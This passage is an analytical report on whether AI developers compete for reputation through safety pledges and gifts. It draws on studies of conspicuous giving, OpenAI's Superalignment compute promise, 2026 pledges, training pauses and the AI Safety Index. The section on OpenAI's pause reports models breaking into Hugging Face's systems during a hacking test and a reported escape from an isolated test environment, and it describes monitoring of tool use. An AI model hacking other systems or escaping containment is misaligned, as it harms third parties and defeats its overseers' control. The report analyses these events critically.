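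Van Vugt and Hardy suggest that a useful gift looks less generous because the giver shares in the bonus. A student who gives 80 pence towards a hopeless target cannot have done it for the £1.50 bonus. They compare this with the potlatch, where the chief who threw two coppers into the sea won admiration for a similar reason.

The status result is less secure than the results in the table because it comes from a small number of groups. The average public gift was also smaller when the target was out of reach, so the largest giver may simply have stood out more. The experiment also did not establish whether the students took waste as a sign of kindness, wealth or intelligence.

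These experiments are nevertheless the most direct evidence that an audience can encourage the wrong kind of spending. They are also worrying because the students admired the giver even though they knew the money would achieve nothing. Expert knowledge might therefore not be enough to stop people from admiring waste. But one student's wasted gift did no harm to the students who judged it, whereas an official responsible for preventing accidents has a much stronger reason to care whether a safety fund works.

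### How much praise do results earn?

In *Moral Reputation and the Psychology of Giving*, Johnson (2019) varied the cost and benefit of a donation independently. Each of 533 Americans read about a single donation and rated how praiseworthy it was from 0 to 10. In one scenario, a woman called Julia gives $20, $200 or $2,000 to a charity, and her money cures the blindness of either one child or ten.

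Multiplying the donation by ten raised praise by 0.40 points, while multiplying the number of people helped by ten raised it by about 0.16, too little to distinguish from no effect. *Dimensions of Altruism* (Johnson, 2018) found a similar pattern when the people helped were Americans instead of foreigners.

Johnson argues that praise is a judgement of character. Donors choose how much to give, and other people can see the amount, whereas the result depends partly on luck and on the charity's work. If this is right, the size of a gift should matter less once people know the donor's character. In a second experiment, 509 people read about donors who regularly gave away about 30 percent of their salaries. For these donors, giving ten times as much added only 0.25 points, while helping ten times as many people added 0.28. Johnson had not predicted the effect of helping more people and advises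 caution about it. If it holds up, a developer with a good reputation could fund dull but effective safety work and still be praised, while a newcomer would earn more praise by making a large donation.

Johnson's results only weakly support the idea that people reward cost, since a donor who gave $2,000 instead of $20 gained less than one point. In *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (2020), Bethany Burum, Martin Nowak and Moshe Hoffman likewise found that observers did not base social rewards on how effective a donation was, but they did not base them on its size either. They argue that people reward what everyone can easily observe and agree on, such as whether someone gave at all.

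Burum, Nowak and Hoffman also found that people paid more attention to effectiveness when helping themselves or their families than when helping strangers. So donors probably don't neglect effectiveness only because it is too hard to calculate. They can consider results when the results matter to them, but they get little credit for doing so when they give to charity. This probably leads them to spend on the wrong things, but not necessarily to spend more.

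*It pays to be nice, but not really nice*, a study in seven countries, gives another reason to doubt that rivals will keep raising their gifts. People judged others more harshly the more selfish they were, but not much more favourably the more selfless they were. In an earlier experiment the paper describes, concertgoers thought less of someone who paid below the suggested donation, but no better of someone who paid above it. If people judge developers this way, each has a strong reason not to be the stingiest but little reason to be the most generous.

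The students in Hardy and Van Vugt's study did reward the most generous member, perhaps because they saw three gifts side by side and were choosing a leader. Johnson's participants saw only one donation. It is hard to say whether curing ten children for $200 is impressive without knowing what other people achieve with the same amount.

Comparing charities can also lead people to reward effectiveness. In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (2014), Lucius Caviola, Nadira Faulmüller and colleagues showed people either one charity or two together. People who saw one charity gave more if it had low administrative costs, regardless of how many lives it saved per dollar. People who saw two based their donations on the lives saved. They apparently cared about results but could not judge them without a comparison.

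Experts might therefore reward good safety work better than the public does, because they compare developers for a living. But Caviola and colleagues told their participants how many lives were saved, and nobody can supply that number for a safety fund meant to prevent a catastrophe. A comparison that listed only developers' budgets could make matters worse by drawing even more attention to the budgets.

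### When a good deed looks self-serving

Because people know that companies want to be admired, they may give them less credit for generosity. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) asked people to judge a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. People rated him less moral if she worked at a homeless shelter (4.8 out of 9) than if she worked at a coffee shop (5.6), even though only his work at the shelter helped homeless people.

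In another experiment, a business owner spends millions to attract customers. Participants rated him 5.7 if he gave the money to charity and 6.3 if he spent it on advertising, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But when the experimenters reminded participants that he could have chosen the other option, the order reversed, with 6.5 for charity and 5.5 for advertising. Newman and Cain conclude that people compare a self-interested donor with a purer donor, but don't think to compare an advertiser with a donor.

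They also tested reactions to a real company, the clothing chain Gap, which had pledged half of its profits from certain products to fight disease. The 206 participants read different versions of the facts, each adding to the one before.

| What participants read about Gap | Moral rating (out of 9) | Liking, trust and willingness to buy (out of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General facts about the company | 5.9 | 5.7 |
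| It gives half of these profits to fight disease | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| It keeps the other half | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| It did not have to give anything | 6.9 | 5.8 |

The donation raised Gap's moral rating by more than a point, but adding one sentence about its profit removed the whole gain. Even without that sentence, the donation barely increased how much people liked or trusted the company, or their willingness to buy from it. Customers' moral admiration may therefore be worth less to a developer than it appears.

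This dislike of mixed motives could distort safety spending. Making a model more reliable prevents harm but also helps to sell it, so the public may give the developer little credit. A grant to a university looks purer, even if it prevents less harm. In another of Newman and Cain's experiments, 93 people imagined hiring a promoter to raise money. Those who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 of extra donations to avoid a promoter who took a share, even though the charity would have been much better off with that promoter. Those who imagined running a corporation gave up about $59,000.

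Expert judges may be less prone to this mistake. When Newman and Cain showed the same participants both the shelter and the coffee shop, the participants rated the man about equally moral in each case and recognised that he did more good at the shelter. Someone who regularly compares developers also sees cases side by side, and should notice that of two companies with selfish motives, the one with good safeguards is better than the one with none.

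It is still partly reasonable to suspect generosity that improves the giver's reputation. In four studies with 1,882 participants, *Relationship-Based Motives for Helping* (2025) found that people judged helping for the sake of reputation less morally good than helping out of virtue. Barclay and Willer found that observers became more sceptical of generosity when people had more to gain by faking it. This scepticism could restrain a contest for status, because as a good reputation becomes more valuable, developers have more reason to spend but their audience may respond less to each dollar.

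Some evidence suggests that competitive givers are not especially nice. Fisher, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Kill them with kindness*, surveyed 103 women and found that those who used kindness to compete scored higher on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others, and lower on agreeableness. The survey was small and relied on self-reports. Its result is also consistent with Batistoni and colleagues' finding that people who helped more were more trustworthy, because most people who help are not trying to beat a rival.

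Not every audience wants a generous leader, either. In Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last*, the researcher Livingston explains that generosity increases people's prestige but makes them look less tough, which can hurt them in a competition. An official who sees AI as a race against another country might prefer a developer that looks ruthless.

### Paying to look green

Car buyers have far more money at stake than students with a pound to spend. The Toyota Prius, a hybrid that runs partly on electricity, has a distinctive shape, whereas some other hybrids look almost the same as ordinary petrol cars. Steven Sexton and Alison Sexton used this difference to study car ownership in Colorado and Washington State in *Conspicuous conservation* (2014). They found that the Prius had an additional advantage in greener communities, which should have favoured all hybrids in much the same way if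 buyers cared only about fuel and emissions. Sexton and Sexton estimated that buyers would pay between $430 and $4,200, depending on where they lived, to signal that they were green.

This is good evidence that people pay extra for good deeds that others can see, and weaker evidence that they make worse choices as a result. A Prius uses less fuel than most cars, so someone who buys one to impress the neighbours may still reduce pollution. The purchase does harm if the buyer would otherwise have spent the money on something better but less visible, such as attic insulation. Sexton and Sexton did not measure this harm. Part of the premium may also have gone to Toyota as profit, in which case society did not lose it.

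Neighbours judge a homeowner by what they can see from the street, such as a Prius. They don't measure the car's emissions or check the attic for insulation. A regulator who inspected the whole house would reward the owner for different things.

### Companies answering their rivals

Companies might copy a rival's good works because they fear falling behind, or because the same scandal or new law affects them all. In *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Jie Cao, Hao Liang and Xintong Zhan separate these explanations by studying close shareholder votes on proposals for more corporate social responsibility, which means what a company does for society or the environment beyond what the law requires. A company where a proposal wins 51 percent of the vote is probably much like one where it wins 49 percent, so which companies narrowly pass a proposal is almost random.

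After a proposal narrowly passed and the company carried it out, its competitors tended to adopt similar practices. Competitors that would have found it hard to catch up also had lower stock returns around the time of the vote. This suggests investors saw the company's good works as a competitive threat.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to the case of a developer responding to another developer's safety pledge. It shows that companies do more when a rival does more, but not that they do too much. The first company might have been neglecting its workers or polluting a river before it improved, in which case copying the improvement was useful. The study also doesn't show that the companies were competing for status. A competitor may have acted to keep its customers, who might have wanted cleaner products for their own sake.

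The managers who approve such spending may gain more from it than their companies do. In *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (2013), Ing-Haw Cheng, Harrison Hong and Kelly Shue studied a 2003 cut in American taxes on dividends. The cut let managers who owned shares keep more of any profit the company paid out, so good works became more expensive for them personally. This should have mattered little to managers with hardly any shares, and managers with very large holdings already had a strong reason to avoid waste. As expected, companies whose managers had moderate holdings reduced their good works the most.

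Cheng, Hong and Shue also looked at close votes on proposals to strengthen shareholders' control. Where these proposals passed, good works grew more slowly. Together the results suggest that some managers spend more on good works than their shareholders would like, perhaps because managers are admired for spending shareholders' money. But that spending is excessive only by the shareholders' standard. The tax study also can't show whether experts would have admired the projects that managers cut.

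Some companies improve what they report without improving what they do. Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou studied this in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (2016), using data on 4,750 public companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They define selective disclosure as reporting relatively harmless environmental effects while leaving out worse ones. For example, a company could look very open by reporting eight of its ten kinds of pollution, even though the two it left out cause most of the damage.

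Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, even though they had more to hide. This was especially true in countries where they faced more scrutiny and more exposure to global norms. A likely reason is that people watch a notorious polluter closely, so it risks more if someone discovers what it left out.

This study looks at what companies say rather than what they spend, and the companies it compares may also differ in other ways. It still suggests that well-informed judges help, because companies choose their disclosures more honestly when someone is likely to check them. Researchers could estimate how much damage a company did even if it reported nothing, since they know roughly how much pollution a steelworks or a power station produces. But they have no comparable way to estimate how much danger an AI developer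 creates. If a developer published eight reassuring test results and withheld two alarming ones, even an expert might not know that anything was missing.

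## What have AI developers pledged and given, and how much did it cost them?

Outsiders cannot easily estimate how much computing power an AI developer gives its safety teams. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a large share of its computing power to safety, and outsiders had to rely on the company and its staff to learn whether it kept the promise. Since then, developers have announced gifts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the cost to the giver often differs considerably from the announced amount.

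### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The promise of computing power appeared in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post announcing a new research team that had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), led the team. OpenAI also used the post to recruit, and the promise would attract researchers because experiments on large models need many chips.

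When it introduced the team, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date to this effort". It also said that it would spread this over four years and that it expected many teams to contribute.

Less than a year later, both leaders left and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all said it never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI gave the team far less than promised in its quarterly computing budgets, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for spare chips between budgets. Most of these people thought the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the start.

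The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the evidence of a shortage is strong. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is less clear, because OpenAI never settled how to calculate the 20 percent. One source told Kahn that the team did not know which of several schedules applied. The table shows how much compute each schedule would have provided if OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023.

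| Reading of the promise | Units in the first year | Units over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent every year | 20 | 80 |
| 5 percent every year | 5 | 20 |
| 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, then the rest | 1 or 2 | 20 |

In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If that is a share of the same 100 units, it matches the last row. Technically, OpenAI could still keep its promise by supplying the other 14 to 17 units before July 2027. But it is hard to believe anyone planned to do so, since OpenAI disbanded the team within the first year.

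The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by one date and excluded anything it acquired later. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, a fixed yearly allocation equal to 5 percent of the total in the first year would be about 0.6 percent in the fourth.

In 2024 several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was keeping its word and had always meant the 20 percent for safety work across the company, not for one team. The original post partly supports this, because OpenAI did write that many teams would contribute. But it promised the compute for controlling superintelligent AI, and it described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate. By 2024 the purpose had become "AI safety" in general. A developer can meet a promise that broad without spending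 anything extra, by counting work it would have done anyway.

OpenAI therefore got the benefit of the promise in 2023, when it was hiring, and could put off the cost of keeping it. The delay eventually hurt OpenAI, which lost Leike and several other safety researchers and received a lot of bad publicity. Outsiders learned of the shortage only because people who knew the team told them. Talking was risky because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising it. (Altman said he had not known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it.) A public promise binds a developer only weakly if the people who can tell whether it is being kept have so much to lose by speaking.

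### The gifts of 2026

The largest commitments of 2026 differ in what they are for, what the developer hands over and how firm they are.

| Commitment | Main purpose | What the developer gives | Stage when announced or reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing, April | Software security | Up to $100 million of model use, plus $4 million in donations | Promised, with a ceiling on the model use |
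| Anthropic: economic research fund, June | Research on jobs and the economy | $200 million | Promised, with few details |
| Anthropic: fellowships, June | Spreading the benefits of AI | $150 million | Promised |
| OpenAI: cyberdefence programme, September | Protecting essential services | $1 billion of subsidised access, training and support | Promised |
| Anthropic: public benefit fund, October | Mostly unspecified | 5 percent of its shares | Needed stockholders' approval |
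| OpenAI Foundation, 2026 | Grants | $1 billion | Promised |
| Anthropic: donation matching, third quarter | Charities | $2 billion, not in cash | Charged in the accounts |

Project Glasswing is the programme in which Anthropic's selected partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in software. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that $4 million went to open-source security organisations, which protect software that anyone may use and alter. A further $100 million was in usage credits for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic priced at five times the price of Opus, its model for complex professional work.

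A credit usually costs the company less than its face value. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company's finances, puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at 2.08 times what it spent on compute and infrastructure. Each dollar of sales therefore took about 48 cents of computing on average, including computers that were not serving customers. At this rate, using up all the credits would cost Anthropic at most $48 million. The cost would be higher if the same chips could have served paying customers, which is possible because by the third quarter Anthropic was renting extra compute at short notice and high prices.

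Unlike most safety programmes, Glasswing has results that people can count. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that the software's maintainers had been told about, a repair rate of about 4 percent. The programme could still turn out to be worthwhile, because repairs take time and a few of the 217 may have been very dangerous. But finding flaws was evidently no longer the hard part, and Anthropic had offered up to 25 times as much in credits for finding and fixing flaws with its model as it gave in cash to the organisations that look after the software. If the work needed more maintainers, this is a small case of over-investment in credits relative to cash.

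In June Anthropic promised $200 million for research trials and for evaluating public policies that might help people whose work AI disrupts. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, notes that few details were available. The company also announced a $150 million fellowship for people early in their careers. Research on how to reduce the harm from job losses may be valuable, but neither programme makes a model safer. They are philanthropy and economic policy, even if they improve a developer's reputation as much as safety work would.

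OpenAI's $1 billion pledge is closer to safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the programme gives water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical help. Such a subsidy can cost OpenAI much less than the announced amount. As an invented example, if the services have a list price of $1 billion, recipients pay 40 percent of that, and providing the services costs OpenAI 50 percent of it, OpenAI would lose only $100 million. Some recipients would probably also stay on as ordinary customers.

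A purely commercial programme can offer almost the same things. According to Sacra, Anthropic committed an initial $100 million to training, technical support and joint marketing with the firms that help sell Claude. OpenAI's choice of recipients is a better argument for counting its programme as a contribution to safety, because an attack on a water utility can harm thousands of people who never chose the utility's software.

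Anthropic's October pledge is much larger than any of these. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the company would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Those shares would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation investors had agreed to in May. Anthropic said that this pledge and its earlier commitments would together direct roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good.

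The fund would remain within Anthropic as a limited-liability company. A charitable foundation with $48 billion would have to distribute at least 5 percent, or $2.4 billion, every year, but a limited-liability company has no such minimum and fewer duties to disclose what it does. Anthropic ruled out spending the money on lobbying but said little about what it would support. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future." Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while keeping control and resisting disclosure. Both are right about the pledge as it stood in October, though Anthropic promised more details within months.

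If the company issues the shares, its other stockholders will bear the cost. Someone who owned $1,000 of Anthropic stock would then own about $950, because the same company would be divided among more shares. The research budget would not change. A company can therefore pledge a very large amount of stock without having to choose between safety and a better product.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, promised $1 billion in 2026 as it expanded its grantmaking. Its grants are weak evidence of what OpenAI itself is willing to give up, because a foundation exists to give money away and the grants don't come out of OpenAI's budget unless the company supplies the money.

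Anthropic's matching of its employees' donations to charity received much less attention, although it is the easiest gift to find in the accounts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for this programme in the third quarter of 2026. Without them, the quarter's operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit of about $1.4 billion. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) treats such charges as a cost to shareholders, although the company leaves them out of the adjusted profit it gives investors. The $2.0 billion is far more than any of the year's cash promises, but it is for general philanthropy, and only part of it is likely to reach AI safety.

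Excluding the shares, the Foundation and the matched donations, the two companies promised up to about $1.45 billion in these programmes. Roughly $1.1 billion of this was for security, of which only $4 million was plainly a cash gift. The security money was all for defending other people's computers, and none of it was for keeping control of the AI itself, the problem the Superalignment team had worked on.

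### The gifts compared with total spending

R&D World, which published Buntz's article, puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, more than its figure for either Merck or Pfizer. The $200 million economic fund equals less than four days of this spending, and the $4 million in donations less than two hours. The gifts are probably even smaller relative to spending than these comparisons suggest, because Anthropic might pay them out over several years.

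Other totals from the same period are poor points of comparison. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives first-half revenue as $16.3 billion, and Anthropic also reported a net loss of over $80 billion. Most of that loss came from notes that investors could exchange for Anthropic's shares. As Anthropic's value rose, it had to record a higher value for the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though it isn't spending. Its operating loss was only $693 million.

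Anthropic has committed to pay $895 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, but the contracts run as late as 2045, so that total is not its current budget. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The economic fund is about 0.3 percent of that amount.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because they come from press reports of what investors said. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion for the second quarter. OpenAI's operating costs were therefore about $19 billion. Even at its full headline value, the $1 billion for cyberdefence equals less than five days of those costs.

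These figures don't show the most important amount, which is each developer's total spending on safety. Anthropic mentions its commitment to AI safety on the cover of its prospectus, but the expenses that Sacra, Rijo and R&D World take from the filings are for research and development, compute and infrastructure, and charitable contributions. None of these categories separates safety from other spending, and US accounting rules don't require companies to separate it.

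The missing figure, spending on safety, is probably much larger than the gifts. If Anthropic devoted 5 percent of its research and development to safety, the share of computing power that Gan's model assumes, it would have spent about $490 million in six months. At 20 percent, it would have spent about $1.9 billion. The difference between these guesses is seven times the $200 million economic fund. Someone who used announced gifts to rank developers by safety spending could easily get the order wrong, because a change of just over two percentage points in the unpublished share would equal the whole fund.

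Other developers are even harder to compare. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies that earn most of their money from advertising, and xAI has become part of SpaceX, so a single research budget may cover search engines or rockets as well as AI. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two leading Chinese developers, are private companies. Company accounts would not show whether a gift from one of these developers was a large or tiny part of its spending on AI.

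### OpenAI's training pause

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had slowed training of its most advanced models. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

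OpenAI gave two reasons. The first was that in July its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking abilities. The second was that other tests then indicated that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety policy requires stricter internal security for a model at that level. Altman wrote that OpenAI would act if it thought capabilities were advancing faster than safety and alignment.

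How much OpenAI lost by pausing is hard to estimate. Liu reports that Altman still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones. OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, sixteen days after the announcement, so any delay to Astra must have been short. The suspended run could matter more, but OpenAI gave no date for resuming it, and nobody outside the company knows when it would otherwise have finished.

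The pause is better evidence of care than a donation of the same value, because it slowed OpenAI in the race for better models and a donation would not have. It also came when OpenAI could not easily spare the time. Its revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, which disappointed some investors, and Anthropic had overtaken it.

Sceptics can also point to the same commercial trouble. Some online commentators quoted by Liu suspected marketing, and one asked whether other developers would copy the story to explain training runs that had gone badly. A developer gives up nothing by stopping a failing run, and outsiders could not tell such a run from one that was going well. OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned, which might help.

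OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. Its models had just attacked another company, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) links the announcement to Senator Bernie Sanders's threat of action in the Senate. Carrying on as before could have hurt OpenAI more than losing two weeks of training.

A less conspicuous part of the announcement may prove more expensive. OpenAI said it would monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluation involving its stronger models when they use tools, aiming to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. If OpenAI ran $5 billion worth of such activity, monitoring would cost $1 billion, as much as the headline value of the cyberdefence programme. This cost recurs and grows with the amount of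 training. The figure is also better defined than the 20 percent of 2023 because OpenAI specified what it is a percentage of, though it is still OpenAI's own estimate.

OpenAI may have made a larger sacrifice a month later. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) presents AI-written summaries of a story in The Verge. According to one, OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its top models from September 20, after one of the models escaped its isolated test environment, and also stopped running these models with tools. Such summaries are unreliable, but if this one is accurate, the second halt went further than the first.

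### Anthropic's change of policy

A developer can also save money by giving up a promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more dangerous. The original version committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 the company replaced it with a version in which pausing depends much more on what competitors do, arguing that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on.

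The change did not alter any published budget, so people who follow only spending announcements would not have noticed it. But it may have been worth more to Anthropic than several of its gifts cost. If there was a one-in-ten chance that the old policy would have forced a pause costing $10 billion, dropping the commitment would have saved the company an expected $1 billion.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. In a close race, a careful developer that stops may only let a careless one take the lead, and announcing a change is more honest than leaving a promise in place and ignoring it. But competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the commitment, and the commitment was informative because it could have become expensive to keep. A promise to pause only if others do costs much less to keep, so a careless developer could make it too.

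Anthropic's later statements take the same position. Buntz reports that in June, days after confidentially submitting a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit if developers could slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI writer's close reading of the October prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

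Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. This suggests that developers choose which sacrifices to display based on their audience. A company might stress its sacrifices when it wants recruits or the public to admire it, but investors may worry that those sacrifices will lose them money.

Under the revised policy, Anthropic still faces extra safety requirements if it meets the definition of dramatic acceleration in progress due to AI. In November Rijo reported a new warning to investors that the company might soon meet this definition. Another amendment eight days later confirmed that it had. The cost will depend on how much the requirements slow the company down.

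Enforcing rules against customers can also be expensive. Anthropic estimated, according to Sacra, that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Not all of these violations were dangerous, since some would have involved only commercial rules. But removing even a fifth of this business would cost Anthropic more in revenue than the whole economic research fund, and it would be hard to publicize in a flattering way.

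### Did developers answer one another?

If developers compete for status through giving, an announcement by one should prompt a similar or larger one from another.

The timing of some announcements is consistent with rivalry. OpenAI set out its goals for sharing the gains from AI on June 8, and Anthropic announced its economic fund and fellowships on June 10. Anthropic pledged its shares on October 18, and the next day Elon Musk pledged to donate some of his shares in SpaceX, which he runs. But Anthropic could hardly have prepared two programmes and a set of economic policy proposals in two days, so it must have planned the spending earlier, even if it may have chosen the date in response to OpenAI. Musk's pledge could be a direct reply, although Pollard and Grantham-Philips write that he had made it "as recently as Monday", which suggests that he had made it before.

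Share offerings explain the timing at least as well as rivalry does. When Anthropic created the economic fund, both companies had recently announced that they were moving towards selling shares to the public. Anthropic pledged the 5 percent eight days before publishing its prospectus. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, said that announcing the pledge then helped potential investors "know what they're buying". A company planning to give away 5 percent of itself would have that reason to tell investors first even if it had no rivals.

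Politicians were also pressing the whole industry. On the day of Anthropic's June announcement, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back" to the public, and Altman had recently discussed public ownership of AI companies with Sanders. Two companies that come under the same pressure at once may act within days of each other without either copying the other. The study of close shareholder votes could distinguish copying from shared pressure because chance decided which company acted first, but nothing comparable happened here.

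The sums rose as they might in an auction, from $104 million in April to $350 million in June, $1 billion in September and a stake worth about $48 billion in October, but the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion came early in the year and does not fit this pattern. The gifts are also hard to compare because they differ in kind. Competition in the potlatch became easier to judge when hosts gave identical trade blankets, but it is hard to say whether $1 billion of subsidised software is a greater gift than $200 million for research. A developer that cannot or will not match a rival's gift can give something of another kind and avoid the comparison.

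The two cyberdefence programmes are the clearest match. Anthropic offered its model to defenders in April, and OpenAI offered its tools to defenders in September, with a headline figure about ten times as large. But Anthropic worked with selected technology partners while OpenAI began with essential services, and five months is a long gap if OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair after the Hugging Face incident, and it launched a powerful new model on the same day as its programme. A week earlier, the two companies had joined more than 100 others in warning that time was running short to improve defences. Both probably saw a real danger and a growing market, and OpenAI may also have wanted to outdo Anthropic.

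Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly matched the other's more costly restraint. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and in the same quarter Anthropic spent $5 billion on extra compute under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its longer contracts. This fits the prediction that competition for status will produce too many grants and too little delay. But it does not prove that Anthropic sped up because OpenAI had slowed down, since some or all of the compute may have served existing customers.

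## Who judges AI developers' safety, and what earns a good reputation?

An AI developer has at least seven audiences: business customers, recruits, investors, regulators, politicians, safety researchers and the public. They look at different things and sometimes want opposite things, so an act that raises a developer's status with one audience can lower it with another. The guests at a potlatch, by contrast, sat together, counted the same blankets and mostly agreed on what a chief of a given rank ought to give.

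### What each audience seems to want

Business customers want to know what a model can do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the publications of 16 companies and found that all of them reported their models' capabilities, which market forces clearly encourage. Customers may also care whether a supplier is well run. In *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the trade publication eWeek said low safety grades raised questions about suppliers' governance, but warned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

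Recruits and employees can judge a developer more closely than outsiders can. OpenAI attracted safety researchers by promising computing power, and several left after the company failed to provide it. Employees also object to some customers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mentions dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts.

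Investors have to decide whether a commitment to safety will cost them money. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic presents its legal form as consistent with its commitment to safety and explains that a trust, whose members are meant to have no financial stake in the company, will generally choose a majority of the directors. A company has to disclose such an arrangement, so the cover is weak evidence that investors like it. The valuation they agreed to in May suggests that they at least tolerate it.

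Regulators increasingly ask for documents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code that requires a safety framework, a written policy for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. California requires large developers to publish one. It can fine them up to $1 million per violation, which is about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every 16 minutes, on average, in the first half of 2026.

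Safety researchers care more about whether a policy would stop a developer. The public mostly sees accidents and lawsuits. One of the institute's reviewers cited a $375 million jury verdict against Meta over children's safety, which is more than most of the industry's safety gifts. There is little direct evidence of how ordinary people judge safety spending, and the experiments on donors suggest only that people may notice the size of a gift more easily than its results.

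### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known attempt to combine these concerns into one grade is the Future of Life Institute's index. The July 2026 edition covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected public information up to June 3 and sent each company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

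The next table compares the results with those of the previous edition, whose scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The maximum score is 4.3. The last column gives SaferAI's separate scores for safety frameworks.

| Developer | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI framework score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
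| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | No framework |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | No framework |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 (F) | No framework |

OpenAI lost its C+ because its score fell by 0.03. News reports such as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) published the letter grades, so a developer just below a boundary has a reason to look for an easy way to raise its score. OpenAI would need to gain only about an eighth of a point in one domain to recover its C+.

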